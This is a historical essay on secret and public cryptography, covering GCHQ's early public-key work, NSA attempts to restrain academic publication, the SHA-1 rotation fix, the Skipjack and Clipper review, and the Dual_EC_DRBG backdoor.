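When Diffie and Hellman wrote in 1976 that new kinds of cipher had mostly come from amateurs, they couldn't have known about a major counterexample, the public-key work that GCHQ was keeping secret. News of outside discoveries didn't reliably reach GCHQ's cryptographers either. Cocks learned that someone else had discovered his method when he read about it in *Scientific American*.

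The last row of the table shows how the open community could test a method in a way that GCHQ could not. Merkle and Hellman's knapsack scheme rests on a problem that is hard in general, and it seemed as sound as RSA until Shamir broke it in 1982. RSA's users therefore had many strangers trying to break the method and reporting what they found, which Williamson wanted but lacked.

### What the agency missed

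Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, accepts that GCHQ discovered the mathematics first but argues that it never understood what it had discovered. He reasons that military keys travel down the chain of command and soldiers have no need to exchange secrets with strangers, so the British did not think of their invention as a way to manage keys, and digital signatures did not occur to them. Alan Konheim, the IBM mathematician who remembered the S-boxes coming back changed, similarly suggests in a 2007 textbook (available online through O'Reilly) that distributing keys would not have been a natural problem for GCHQ's cryptographers to study.

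Both men are wrong about keys. The military set Ellis to work on that problem. In his 1970 report, he named "remote key setting" as a very profitable use for non-secret encryption, and Williamson's second scheme only produces keys.

Schneier's claim about signatures is better supported. A digital signature reverses the steps of public-key encryption. The owner applies the secret exponent to a document, and anyone can apply the public one and check that the document reappears. Only the owner can produce the signature, because nobody else has the secret exponent. Cocks's formulas would have allowed this in 1973, but Ellis's history mentions the idea only in the title of the MIT paper. GCHQ worried about impostors for years while it had most of the solution. Cocks's slides suggest that Diffie and Hellman's work showed Ellis how to deal with the authentication problem.

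A lack of strangers to talk to doesn't fully explain the oversight, because public-key cryptography also had military uses. Campbell reports that by 1986 American engineers had put RSA into sealed boxes around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so that each side could trust the measurements that verified an arms treaty. A leading designer of such systems had first heard of the idea from *Scientific American*.

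Cocks agrees with the critics about commerce. He told Chalkdust that hardly anyone outside governments used cryptography at the time and that he did not foresee where the technology would go. RSA Data Security, which marketed the MIT method, was sold for $200 million in 1996.

Diffie had heard a rumour about the British work, probably through the NSA, and went to Cheltenham in September 1982 to meet Ellis. According to Singh, Diffie was about to drive away when he asked how Ellis had invented public-key cryptography. After a long pause, Ellis whispered that "you people did much more with it than we did". Diffie gave Peter Wayner of the *New York Times* a slightly different version, in which Ellis made the remark within an hour of their meeting. Wayner's 1997 article appears in UC Irvine's *History of Public-Key Cryptography* (2000).

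Ellis gave his own account in a classified memo that month, which Bomgardner summarises. He and Diffie went to a pub called the Star and drank three pints of strong cider each. Diffie suddenly asked how Ellis had come to invent non-secret encryption, and Ellis answered, "that is what you did. Who said I did?" Afterwards he walked Diffie around town and gave him black tea until he was fit to drive. The famous remark, which is true whether or not Ellis made it, does not appear in Bomgardner's summary. Ellis had good reason to leave it out of a memo to his employers, since it comes close to a confession and Diffie had been drinking.

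### The disclosure

GCHQ nearly told the story much earlier. Walton told Singh that the agency began to consider it in 1984, because it wanted customers outside the military and the diplomatic service and thought some public credit would help. Then Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, caused a scandal with his memoir *Spycatcher*, and the managers lost their nerve. This explains why the agency kept Ellis's history internal for ten more years after he wrote in 1987 that it was "now appropriate to tell the story".

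GCHQ finally disclosed the work in 1997 because Cocks had been invited to speak at a conference in Cirencester. He was due to present new, unclassified work on RSA, and someone in the audience might have asked whether he had invented RSA. Under GCHQ's rules, Singh writes, he would have had to lie. A GCHQ spokesman gave Wayner a different reason, the new Labour government's drive for openness. Ellis died on 25 November. The agency put his history of the work on its website on 16 December, and *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (Gutmann, 1997) passed the news to a cryptography mailing list the same day. Cocks spoke on 18 December.

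### Dating a secret discovery

Any reader could check the mathematics in these papers in an afternoon. But the whole claim was about dates, which were harder to verify because by December 1997 anyone could have written a correct account of RSA and dated it 1973.

CESG had also converted the papers to web pages. It said that it had not otherwise edited them, but according to Campbell it was unwilling to hand over copies of the originals. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, called this "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, wondered whether somebody had altered the papers to credit them to CESG and keep GCHQ's name out of them.

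The retyped texts contain slips. In Williamson's 1976 note, one step of the calculation takes 25 milliseconds, but his total of five minutes is correct only if it takes 25 microseconds, so somebody probably mistyped μ as m. Two of the papers also disagree with each other, which a forger would probably have avoided. Williamson wrote in January 1974 that Cocks's method transmits two bits for every bit of message, but Cocks wrote that one N can serve for many blocks of text, which brings the ratio close to one. Perhaps Williamson was counting a fresh N with every block, or had seen a different version of Cocks's note.

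In March 2016 GCHQ released scans of Ellis's two 1970 reports to accompany a speech by its director, Robert Hannigan, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*. The National Security Archive, a research library in Washington, holds a scan of Ellis's *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*. It has SECRET on its pages and a summary at the front that the retyped version in circulation lacks. People who compared the two found no other differences except in layout and typing. The scan also carries CESG's name and the report number 3006, which counts against Anderson's suggestion. But GCHQ supplied the scans too, so a determined sceptic can still doubt them.

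Better evidence comes from people who had no part in preparing the 1997 release. On 15 October 1976 Andrew Arenth of the NSA wrote in a memo about Diffie and Hellman's work that Williamson had already described a method based on logarithms over a finite field in a top-secret paper of 1974. The memo predates the MIT paper by six months and the disclosure by 21 years. Burksblog's *NSA Critiques Public Key Cryptography* (2013) points to a secret NSA review from 1986 that cites all three Britons. Diffie's trip to Cheltenham shows that the rumour was already circulating in 1982, and Campbell reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, though he had more to lose from it than almost anyone.

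This evidence is strong for Ellis and for Williamson's first scheme, but weaker for Cocks, because Bomgardner's account of the 1976 memo does not mention him and the 1986 review came nine years after RSA. The date of his work rests on GCHQ's own papers, Williamson's reference to him in January 1974, and what he and his colleagues remember. Inventing all of that would still take an elaborate conspiracy, with little to gain from it.

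Bobby Inman, a former director of the NSA, made a rival claim that his agency had discovered public-key cryptography before Diffie and Hellman. According to Campbell, he dated the discovery to the early 1970s. According to the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in CSL's *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, he claimed a lead of a decade without substantiating it. A related story traces the invention to a memorandum of June 1962, in which President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Karn (1997), in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, quotes Bellovin's report that a speaker had made this claim at a colloquium while Gustavus Simmons, a specialist in the field, nodded vigorously. But Bellovin, who had read the memorandum, told Wayner that he saw nothing in it that would require public-key cryptography.

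No document has come out to support the claim that the NSA discovered public-key cryptography first. Arenth, writing inside the agency in 1976, credited the idea to Williamson, although he may not have known about all his colleagues' work. In 2021 the agency put the three Britons in its Hall of Honor. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits them with the discovery, though it muddles the details and attributes Cocks's factoring method to Ellis. It would be strange for the NSA to publish this if it had made the discovery first. The most likely explanation is Campbell's, that the British had shared their work and somebody briefed Inman badly.

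GCHQ's mathematicians were as good as the best outside the agency, and for a few years they were ahead. But the agency kept this competence hidden and never asked outsiders to defer to it. Diffie was the one outsider who came to Cheltenham and asked about the work. Ellis, by his own account, denied being a cryptographer, and nobody should have deferred to that answer.

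## The NSA's warnings against open cryptography research

After Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, the NSA, unlike GCHQ, asked academics to withhold some of their work. It said that publication would harm national security but that it could not show them the evidence. According to the internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the agency regarded the Diffie-Hellman technique as classified, even though it accepted that the two men had found it without seeing secret material.

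The NSA described the harm in general terms. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) sets out two concerns. Foreign governments might learn from the open literature that their ciphers were weak, or adopt stronger ones, and the NSA would lose traffic it could read. Academics might also rediscover the principles behind American ciphers and so help other countries to attack them. This second problem could last for decades. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the NSA was designing equipment to last until 2030 and still using some machines from soon after the Second World War. Both concerns make sense, but outsiders could not judge how much traffic was at stake.

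### Meyer's letter and the Cornell symposium

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers. He warned that federal arms-export regulations covered cryptography, and that the society and its authors might face prosecution. He gave only his home address, but two reporters from the journal *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. In 1978 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

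A legal threat is easier to check than a claim about intelligence, because a lawyer can read the law. Hellman wrote to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, conceding that secrecy about ciphers had greatly helped the Allies in the war. But he argued that computers had since created a commercial need for cryptography, and that failing to meet it threatened national security. Schwartz found that neither the executive order on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act seemed to prevent publication of unclassified research on ciphers. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 was more worrying, since a prosecutor might stretch it to cover a talk, though the First Amendment might defeat such a case. Schwartz thought Hellman could legally go on publishing. He added informally that Stanford would defend Hellman, but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

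Three days later, on 10 October 1977, Hellman and his students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig were due to present their work at a symposium at Cornell. Schwartz advised against letting the students speak, because the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. Merkle and Pohlig wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. They stood on the stage while Hellman gave their papers, and the government took no action.

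Government officials soon contradicted Meyer's reading of the law. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the president's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional to the extent that they stopped scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. Admiral Inman, the NSA's director, disagreed with the opinion, but in January 1979 he said publicly that he knew of no limits on publishing such work in the United States or exporting the publications.

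Hellman had tried to avoid the conflict. He told Schwartz that he had asked the NSA's staff which research areas to avoid, and that they would not say. They had a good reason to refuse, because if they had told him not to study how differences between messages pass through a cipher, they would have revealed the attack that IBM was keeping secret for them. But without an answer, a researcher who wanted to defer to the agency had to give up the whole subject, including the parts that the agency didn't mind.

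### Secrecy orders and research grants

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the invention secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It did not explain the order, say how long it would last, or tell him whether he could appeal. Carl Nicolai and his fellow inventors in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. The NSA had requested both orders. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's in June 1978 and the Seattle inventors' in October.

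Inman called the Davida order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, since the material had already been published. Secret knowledge does not prevent this kind of mistake, and outsiders are well placed to catch it. Inman had approved the other order, on the scrambler, himself. His reviewers disagreed about whether it deserved secrecy, and he thought the agency should "err on the side of national security" when in doubt. This is a reasonable rule for an agency whose job is to protect secrets, but it means the agency could issue a secrecy order without its experts being convinced. Inman then required a board of senior employees to approve any new order. By 1980 the NSA had only seven in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

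The agency also made unsupported claims about its legal powers. In spring 1977 two of its officials suggested to the National Science Foundation that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The foundation had already checked and learned that no such directive covered research, and the House Committee on Government Operations later found no law, policy or regulation to support the claim. The agency could still have been right about foreign ciphers, but its legal claims were the ones outsiders could check, and they give little reason for confidence in the others.

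The NSA also could not reliably tell in advance which research would matter. It had reviewed and approved the grant application that funded Ronald Rivest's work on RSA. According to its internal history, his wording was too general for anyone to spot the threat. By 1980 the agency was more cautious, and Inman wrote to the foundation that publishing the results of new proposals by Rivest and Leonard Adleman would probably do serious harm to national security. He suggested that the two researchers ask the NSA for money instead. Adleman did not want NSA funds because he feared the agency might classify his results. The foundation paid for both projects, but required Adleman to report anything that might need classifying and to delay publication for up to sixty days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected to the same terms in Rivest's grant, partly because it already sent its cryptography papers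 to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

### From a failed bill to voluntary review

Inman had become director on the day Meyer wrote his letter. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that the academics' interest had puzzled him, because the only early buyers of encryption besides governments were drug dealers. He went to California to ask the academics, and learned that they were trying to protect commercial computer systems, a problem the NSA had not yet noticed.

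An internal panel gave Inman three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or try voluntary measures. It thought the damage was already too serious for the agency to do nothing. Inman first sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which can make information secret even if someone with no government connection discovers it. The agency's history describes the bill as "dead on arrival", because Congress and the Carter administration both wanted to loosen the Pentagon's controls.

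He then argued the case in public. In his 1979 speech he said he could not go into detail without exposing secrets, but had "not lightly accepted" the view that unrestricted research was a threat. He also proposed that the government should bear the burden of proof for any restriction, and that a court should review each one. In March 1980 he told a House subcommittee that there were documented cases of publications causing the loss of vital information, which he could not describe at an open hearing. He said the House intelligence committee had seen them and could report its conclusions without the details. He was offering the public the judgment of people who had seen the evidence, which was much better than simply asking for trust.

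The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, had meanwhile set up a Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The general counsel suggested that they accept, provisionally and on faith, that open cryptography could sometimes endanger national security. In May 1980 they voted seven to one to consider restraints on that basis. None of them obtained a security clearance, and one observer, the mathematician Cipher Deavours, complained that few of them knew any cryptology.

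The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it had not been able to assess the need for secrecy. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial on these terms:

- The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal.
- It would return them promptly, explaining any changes or delays it wanted "to the extent feasible".
- An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
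- Authors and journals could ignore the result, or not take part at all.

Davida, a member, dissented. He argued that nobody could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It thought two had implications for national security, and everyone was satisfied with the solution in both cases. Accounts differ on whether the scheme ended. Inman recalled that it lasted a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. But the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with only a few requests for changes over the years and apparently no lasting harm to research. Perhaps the scheme formally remained in place after most authors had stopped using it.

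People who knew the secrets saw a problem in two of 46 papers, the best public measure of how often this happened. This suggests that the NSA itself considered most of the field harmless. It doesn't settle the agency's main worry, that a single "blockbuster" paper would slip through. Even if one paper in fifty were a blockbuster, there would be about a 40 percent chance of finding none among 46. Researchers with the most sensitive papers may also have been the least willing to submit them.

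### How the warning compares with what happened

Part of the NSA's warning was right. Inman testified in 1980 that the government had already examined every idea the public sector had produced, usually some years earlier. He was more worried that academics would catch up during the next decade. Around 1990 Biham and Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, and NTT strengthened its FEAL cipher in response to the new attacks. This was a clear example of foreign users repairing their ciphers because of published research, as the NSA had feared.

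In 1979 Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, predicted in the agency's internal journal that its technical advantage would "certainly be eroded" as the rest of the world learned about cryptography. Four decades later, Bomgardner, writing for the NSA's history centre, concluded that "the cryptologic world did not end" and that the agency went on doing its job successfully. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that people had adopted the academics' ideas much more slowly than he expected, so less foreign traffic became unreadable and the consequences were less dramatic than he had feared. He said that good systems were available but there was no demand for them outside governments. American exports of cryptographic devices, nearly all voice scramblers, came to only $1.8 million in fiscal year 1979.

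The forecast depended on how quickly foreign governments and companies would buy encryption and use it properly. The NSA knew which foreign ciphers it could break, but this gave it no special insight into the market. The academics had a better idea of where commercial computing was going, although they too may have overestimated how quickly people would adopt cryptography.

Inman has also changed his mind about what mattered most. If he had to decide again, he said, he would ask how quickly researchers could provide systems to protect companies' information as well as the government's. He cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter as an example of the harm that weak private security can do. A 1981 report for the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had already warned that vulnerable civilian systems might increasingly threaten national security, broadly defined.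 When the NSA warned against publication, it gave much more weight to the intelligence it might lose than to the security that publication might provide.

Hellman has regrets too, although events mostly supported him. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that during the dispute he had stopped trying to work out what was right and had followed his ego, thinking he would never have more influence on society. He recognised this later while watching a documentary in which Manhattan Project scientists explained why they had kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat. He thought they had decided what they wanted to do and then found reasons for it. He would still have done most of what he did, but it "could have been something as bad as inventing nuclear weapons", and his way of deciding would not have stopped him.

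The best defense of the NSA is that the public record may understate the harm. When a foreign government adopts a cipher that the agency can't break, the loss is secret, while everyone can see the benefits of secure online banking. Inman's assurance is only weak evidence against this, because he had left the NSA for the CIA by 1982, before most of the world used any encryption. The damage may also have been small because the government's export controls and official standards slowed the spread of products based on the research that academics published.

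In one loss that did become public, Libya changed its codes and bought new cipher equipment from a Swiss firm in 1986, after American officials revealed that they had deciphered Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin disco. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) cites this as evidence that a country can lose its sources through disclosure. The case supports that claim, but the disclosure came from officials, not from an academic paper.

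### The 1996 inspection

The public could not examine the secret losses. Inman had argued in 1982 that public debate about the reasons for protecting information was unworkable, because those reasons were often "even more sensitive than the basic technical information itself". People with security clearances could still examine the losses, however. In 1993 Congress asked the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to study cryptography policy, and directed the NSA to cooperate. The council appointed sixteen people, thirteen of whom obtained clearances and received classified briefings. They tried to ask the questions a well-meaning sceptic would ask.

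The thirteen disagreed, concluding in the National Research Council's *Synthesis, Findings, and Recommendations* (1996) that the country could reasonably debate cryptography policy without classified material. Such material was important to particular operations but not essential to the general argument. The full committee judged that the advantages of wider use of cryptography outweighed the disadvantages.

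The Senate staff of 1978 were independent of the NSA but relied on its judgment of the mathematics. The 1996 committee was partly funded by the Defense Department, but it had its own experts. Its members included both Hellman and Ann Caracristi, whom Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* identifies as a former NSA deputy director. The committee admitted that it could not know whether an agency had withheld something. But the agencies were defending their policies and had strong reason to present their best evidence, so anything they left out is unlikely to have helped their case. In 1978 the NSA was answering an accusation, which gave it more reason to leave things out.

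The finding is about the policy debate of the 1990s. Cryptographers had been publishing freely for years by then, and the secrets may have mattered more in 1977. The committee also accepted that officials need classified details to decide what to do in a specific case. A researcher could therefore reject the NSA's general warning and still take seriously its objection to a particular paper.

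## Unexplained NSA designs after DES: SHA, Skipjack and Dual_EC_DRBG

Between 1993 and 2006 the NSA supplied three more algorithms for public use without fully explaining any of them. It changed one operation in the hash function SHA without disclosing why, kept the entire cipher Skipjack secret for five years, and did not say how it chose two constants in the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Someone who knew that the DES S-boxes had turned out to be sound might have trusted the agency each time. That trust would have been well placed for SHA and Skipjack, but Dual_EC_DRBG almost certainly contained a backdoor.

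### The added rotation in SHA

NIST issued the Secure Hash Algorithm in 1993 as the federal standard for fingerprinting documents. In April 1994 it announced a correction to what it called "a minor flaw that government mathematicians discovered". Three months later, NIST's *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994) stated that the flaw had made the standard "less secure than had been thought", but still did not describe the flaw. The government approved the corrected version in 1995. Cryptographers now call the original SHA-0 and the corrected version SHA-1.

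SHA takes in a message 16 words at a time, each word being 32 bits long. It expands the 16 words to 80 and mixes them one after another into a 160-bit running result, which becomes the fingerprint. In SHA-0, each new word is the XOR of four earlier ones:

W(i) = W(i−3) XOR W(i−8) XOR W(i−14) XOR W(i−16)

SHA-1 does the same and then rotates the new word left by one bit, so the leftmost bit moves to the right-hand end. According to *Thoughts on the NSA's correction to SHA* (1994), a mailing list post, this takes exactly one more line of assembly language.

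Four years later, outsiders found a reason for the change. *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*, published in 1998 by Chabaud and Joux of a French military electronics centre, describes an attack that works on SHA-0 but not on SHA-1. The attack looks for a collision, a pair of different messages with the same fingerprint. Anyone can find a collision in a 160-bit hash function by hashing about 2^80 messages until two match. The attack on SHA-0 takes about 2^61 steps, roughly half a million times fewer.

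Their method is related to differential cryptanalysis. The attacker flips one bit in one of the 80 words, which changes the running result, and then flips one bit in each of the next five words to cancel the change. If all six flips work as intended, the original and altered messages produce the same result. But the attacker chooses only the first 16 words, and the expansion formula determines the other 64, so the flips across all 80 words must be consistent with that formula.

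In SHA-0 this is easy to arrange, because XOR never moves a bit to another position. If two messages differ only in the second bit of some of their words, the 80 expanded words can differ only in that bit too. The attacker can therefore treat each bit position as a separate problem with 16 input bits and 80 output bits. A computer can check all 65,536 possible inputs almost instantly, and some of the usable patterns need only 27 disturbances.

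The rotation in SHA-1 carries differences from one position to the next, which merges the 32 small problems into one large one. Chabaud and Joux concluded that a usable pattern in SHA-1 would almost certainly need at least 100 disturbances. Each disturbance divides the chance of success by at least four, so the attack would take at least 2^200 tries, far too many to be practical. They thought the new expansion seemed designed to counter this kind of attack.

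Nobody could carry out 2^61 steps in 1998, so Chabaud and Joux tested the method by finding collisions in simplified versions of SHA-0 and in the first 35 of its 80 rounds. Joux announced a collision in the full SHA-0 in August 2004, after 80,000 hours of processor time. Peyrin (2007) presented a faster attack in a talk titled *Collisions on SHA-0 in one hour*.

SHA-1 lasted longer, but in February 2005 researchers announced a way to break it in theory, according to NIST's *Submissions Requested for Crypto Hash Workshop* (2005). Researchers from CWI Amsterdam and Google disclosed the first practical collision technique in February 2017, according to Vumetric's *Goodbye SHA-1* (2022). The rotation therefore delayed the first real collision by about thirteen years compared with SHA-0. NIST plans to stop using SHA-1 in its last remaining protocols by the end of 2030.

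The NSA was right about the flaw, but its lead was much shorter than it had been with DES. Xiaoyun Wang found an attack on SHA-0 in 1997, only three years after the announcement. The agency had let a flawed design become a federal standard before its mathematicians noticed the problem. People who took the correction on trust in 1994 were relying on an agency that had just admitted a mistake in the same algorithm. The admission was some evidence that the NSA was honest, but also that it was fallible.

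### Five reviewers and a secret cipher

Skipjack was part of a plan to let police keep tapping telephones. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls with Skipjack and send a copy of each call's key along with the call, encrypted so that only the government could recover it. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, two agencies would each hold half of the information needed to recover the keys and would release it to investigators with legal authority.

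Because Skipjack was secret, NIST invited eleven outside experts to study it on the public's behalf, on condition that they obtained security clearances. Six declined. The other five, including Walter Tuchman, formerly of IBM's DES team, reported their findings that July in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993).

The Skipjack reviewers had much better access than the Senate staff of 1978. Skipjack's designer described the whole algorithm to them, with a reason for each feature, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team explained how dozens of people had tried to break it. But the reviewers met for only six days and finished about five weeks after they started. They admitted that an evaluation on the NSA's scale would take many man-years, so they concentrated on the agency's process and added some tests.

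| What the reviewers did | What it could have caught |
|---|---|
| Worked out the time to try every 80-bit key | A key that was too short |
| Ran statistical tests on an NSA supercomputer | Obvious patterns in the ciphertext |
| Looked for an attack by differential cryptanalysis | A weakness to the best-known public attack |
| Tested the all-zeros and all-ones keys, and the symmetry found in DES | Some quirks of the kind DES has |
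| Compared Skipjack with the NSA's classified ciphers | A design plainly worse than the agency's own |
| Questioned NSA staff about their evaluation | Careless work |

None of these tests would reliably catch a clever backdoor. A cipher with a hidden weakness can pass every statistical test, because its designer will have made it look random to everyone else. NSA staff also helped program and run the tests, though Denning sensibly asked Martin Hellman, the agency's best-known critic, to suggest some.

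The reviewers nevertheless concluded that there was "no significant risk" of a shortcut. Their own work could not support so strong a conclusion, and they relied heavily on what the NSA had told them about its evaluation. Anyone could repeat the arithmetic behind their conclusion about brute force. Skipjack's key is 24 bits longer than that of DES, so if the cost of computing halves every eighteen months, breaking Skipjack will cost as much in 2029 as breaking DES did in 1993.

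They also concluded that Skipjack would be just as strong if its design were public. Outsiders could test this claim after the government declassified the cipher on 24 June 1998. *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) lists papers from the next day onward. Within about a week, the researchers had shown that removing three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations would let an attacker break the altered cipher in seconds on a personal computer.

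*Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005; first presented in 1999) describes the best attack on a version close to the real Skipjack. It uses a difference that can never occur, whereas ordinary differential cryptanalysis looks for differences that occur unusually often.

Skipjack divides its 64-bit block into four words. If two messages differ only in the second word as they enter round 5, their fourth words must be equal after round 16. But if the same two messages differ only in the first word after round 28, their fourth words must have been different after round 16. The first difference therefore never leads to the second, whatever the key. An attacker can rule out any key under which some pair of messages would have shown this impossible pattern.

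With 2^34 chosen messages and 2^64 bits of memory (about two million terabytes), the attack finds the key of a 31-round version of Skipjack four times faster than trying every key. It fails on the full 32-round cipher because ruling out the wrong keys then takes longer than trying them.

The one-round margin could reflect precise design or luck. According to the encyclopedia article *Impossible differential cryptanalysis*, the result led Bruce Schneier to speculate that the NSA had not known of the technique, presumably because a designer who knew of it would have left a larger margin. But an agency that knew exactly how far the attack reached might have accepted a margin of one round. The design offers weak evidence that the NSA did know. Skipjack uses two types of round in alternating groups of eight, and Biham and colleagues found that groups of five would have extended the impossible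 pattern from 24 rounds to 27. The evidence is weak because four groups of eight is also the obvious way to divide 32 rounds.

### The flaw in the escrow mechanism

The reviewers had put off judging the rest of the Clipper system until a later report, and the problem was in that part. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), Matt Blaze recalls that when he was a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, the NSA lent him encryption cards that used the same escrow system and agreed that he could publish whatever he learned.

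To make sure that users sent the government its copy of the key, a receiving Clipper chip would not decrypt a message until it had checked the escrow data sent with it. In 1994 Blaze found that this check was so weak that a user could get a chip to accept escrow data that was useless to investigators and still have the full protection of Skipjack. He did this without knowing how the cipher worked. The *New York Times* put the story at the top of its front page.

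NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* correctly said that the flaw did not help anyone read other people's messages. It also quoted Blaze's view that the method was too slow for telephone calls, and said that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a determined user could defeat the escrow feature.

This may be true, but if so, it weakens the case for secrecy. The 1993 reviewers had given two reasons for classifying Skipjack: to protect the NSA's design techniques, and to stop people from building devices that used the cipher without the escrow. If the government already knew that users could get round the escrow on the official chips, the second reason was much weaker than it sounded.

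Skipjack was sound but the escrow system around it was flawed, perhaps because the NSA had far more practice with ciphers than with escrow. It had designed and attacked ciphers for decades, and Skipjack belonged to a family it had developed around 1980. By Blaze's account, the agency designed the escrow system in a hurry after learning that AT&T planned to sell a telephone scrambler that used ordinary DES. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even with a better escrow system, because it required special hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free.

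### How Dual_EC_DRBG works

Encryption needs random numbers, especially for keys. A computer can collect only a little true randomness, so software uses a random-number generator to produce many more numbers from it. The generator holds a secret number, called its state, and repeatedly uses it to produce an output and a new state. Anyone who learns the state can predict every later output. Some outputs are public because web browsers and servers exchange random numbers unencrypted before they agree on a key.

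Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two to get another. Adding s copies of a point P together gives the point sP. Calculating sP is quick even when s is enormous, but nobody has published a feasible way to recover s from P and sP. The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q. When its state is s, it calculates sQ and sP. It outputs most of the digits of sQ's horizontal coordinate and uses the horizontal coordinate of sP as its next state.

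Suppose someone knows a number e for which P = eQ. They see an output, work out the point sQ from it, and multiply by e:

e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

This gives the attacker the generator's next state, which lets them predict all its later output. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, but they can try all 65,536 possible values for the missing bits.

The same method works with the remainders used earlier for Williamson's schemes, with powers in place of multiples. Let Q be 5, let e be 3, and take remainders after division by 23, so that P is the remainder of 5^3, which is 10. If the state is 7, the output is the remainder of 5^7, which is 17, and the next state is the remainder of 10^7, which is 14. The attacker sees only the 17, but can find the next state from it, because the remainder of 17^3 is also 14. The next output will therefore be the remainder of 5^14, which is 13.

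These numbers are the same as in the example of Williamson's key exchange because the calculation is the same. Every time the generator runs, it in effect establishes a shared secret with whoever holds e.

A suitable e always exists, because on these curves every nonzero point is a multiple of every other, but it's possible that nobody knows it. Someone who picks e first and calculates P from it, or does the equivalent for Q, knows e. If the two points were chosen independently, there is no feasible way to find it.

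### Warnings, documents and withdrawal

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) gives the fullest history. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a workshop, where Q came from. Johnson answered that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that Q could have been generated in a standard, open way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. That private key is the secret that opens the backdoor. Kelsey later wrote that he had not seen why this mattered.

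Two researchers at the Canadian company Certicom, Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone, had described the backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG in a patent application by January 2005, along with ways of using it and ways of avoiding it. The US Patent Office sent the application to the Defense Department, which recommended against a secrecy order. The NSA later did the same, although it had sought such an order for a cheap voice scrambler in 1978. The application appeared online in July 2006. The officials who read it may have worried that an order would draw attention to the generator, or they may not have cared.

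NIST published the standard in June 2006, with Dual_EC_DRBG as one of four generators. Academics in Norway and the Netherlands had already shown that Dual_EC_DRBG's output was measurably uneven, which is a defect in a random-number generator, but NIST did not correct it.

Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, issued the public warning in August 2007 in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They did not know the real e, so they tested the attack with a Q of their own. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They complained that nobody outside could tell whether the designer knew e, but said explicitly that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. They suggested either dropping about half of each output, which would leave an attacker far too much to guess, or generating a fresh random Q for each user.

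In November 2007, Schneier advised readers of *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* not to use the generator under any circumstances, and remarked that it was too slow for anyone to choose willingly. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had, "or will ever have", the secret numbers, and kept the generator in the standard. Most academic cryptographers assumed that nobody sensible would use it and that the matter was therefore closed.

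In September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on secret documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to the *Times*, NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, written the standard and pushed it on the international standards body. Dozens of commercial software libraries included the generator, and it was the default in BSAFE, a widely used library from RSA Security. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make it the default. The company denied ever knowingly putting a backdoor in its products.

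In 2014 Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and several others replaced the Dual_EC_DRBG constants in four software libraries with their own and attacked the encryption that protects web pages. With 16 processors, they broke a connection made with one version of BSAFE in under three seconds and one made with the other version in about an hour.

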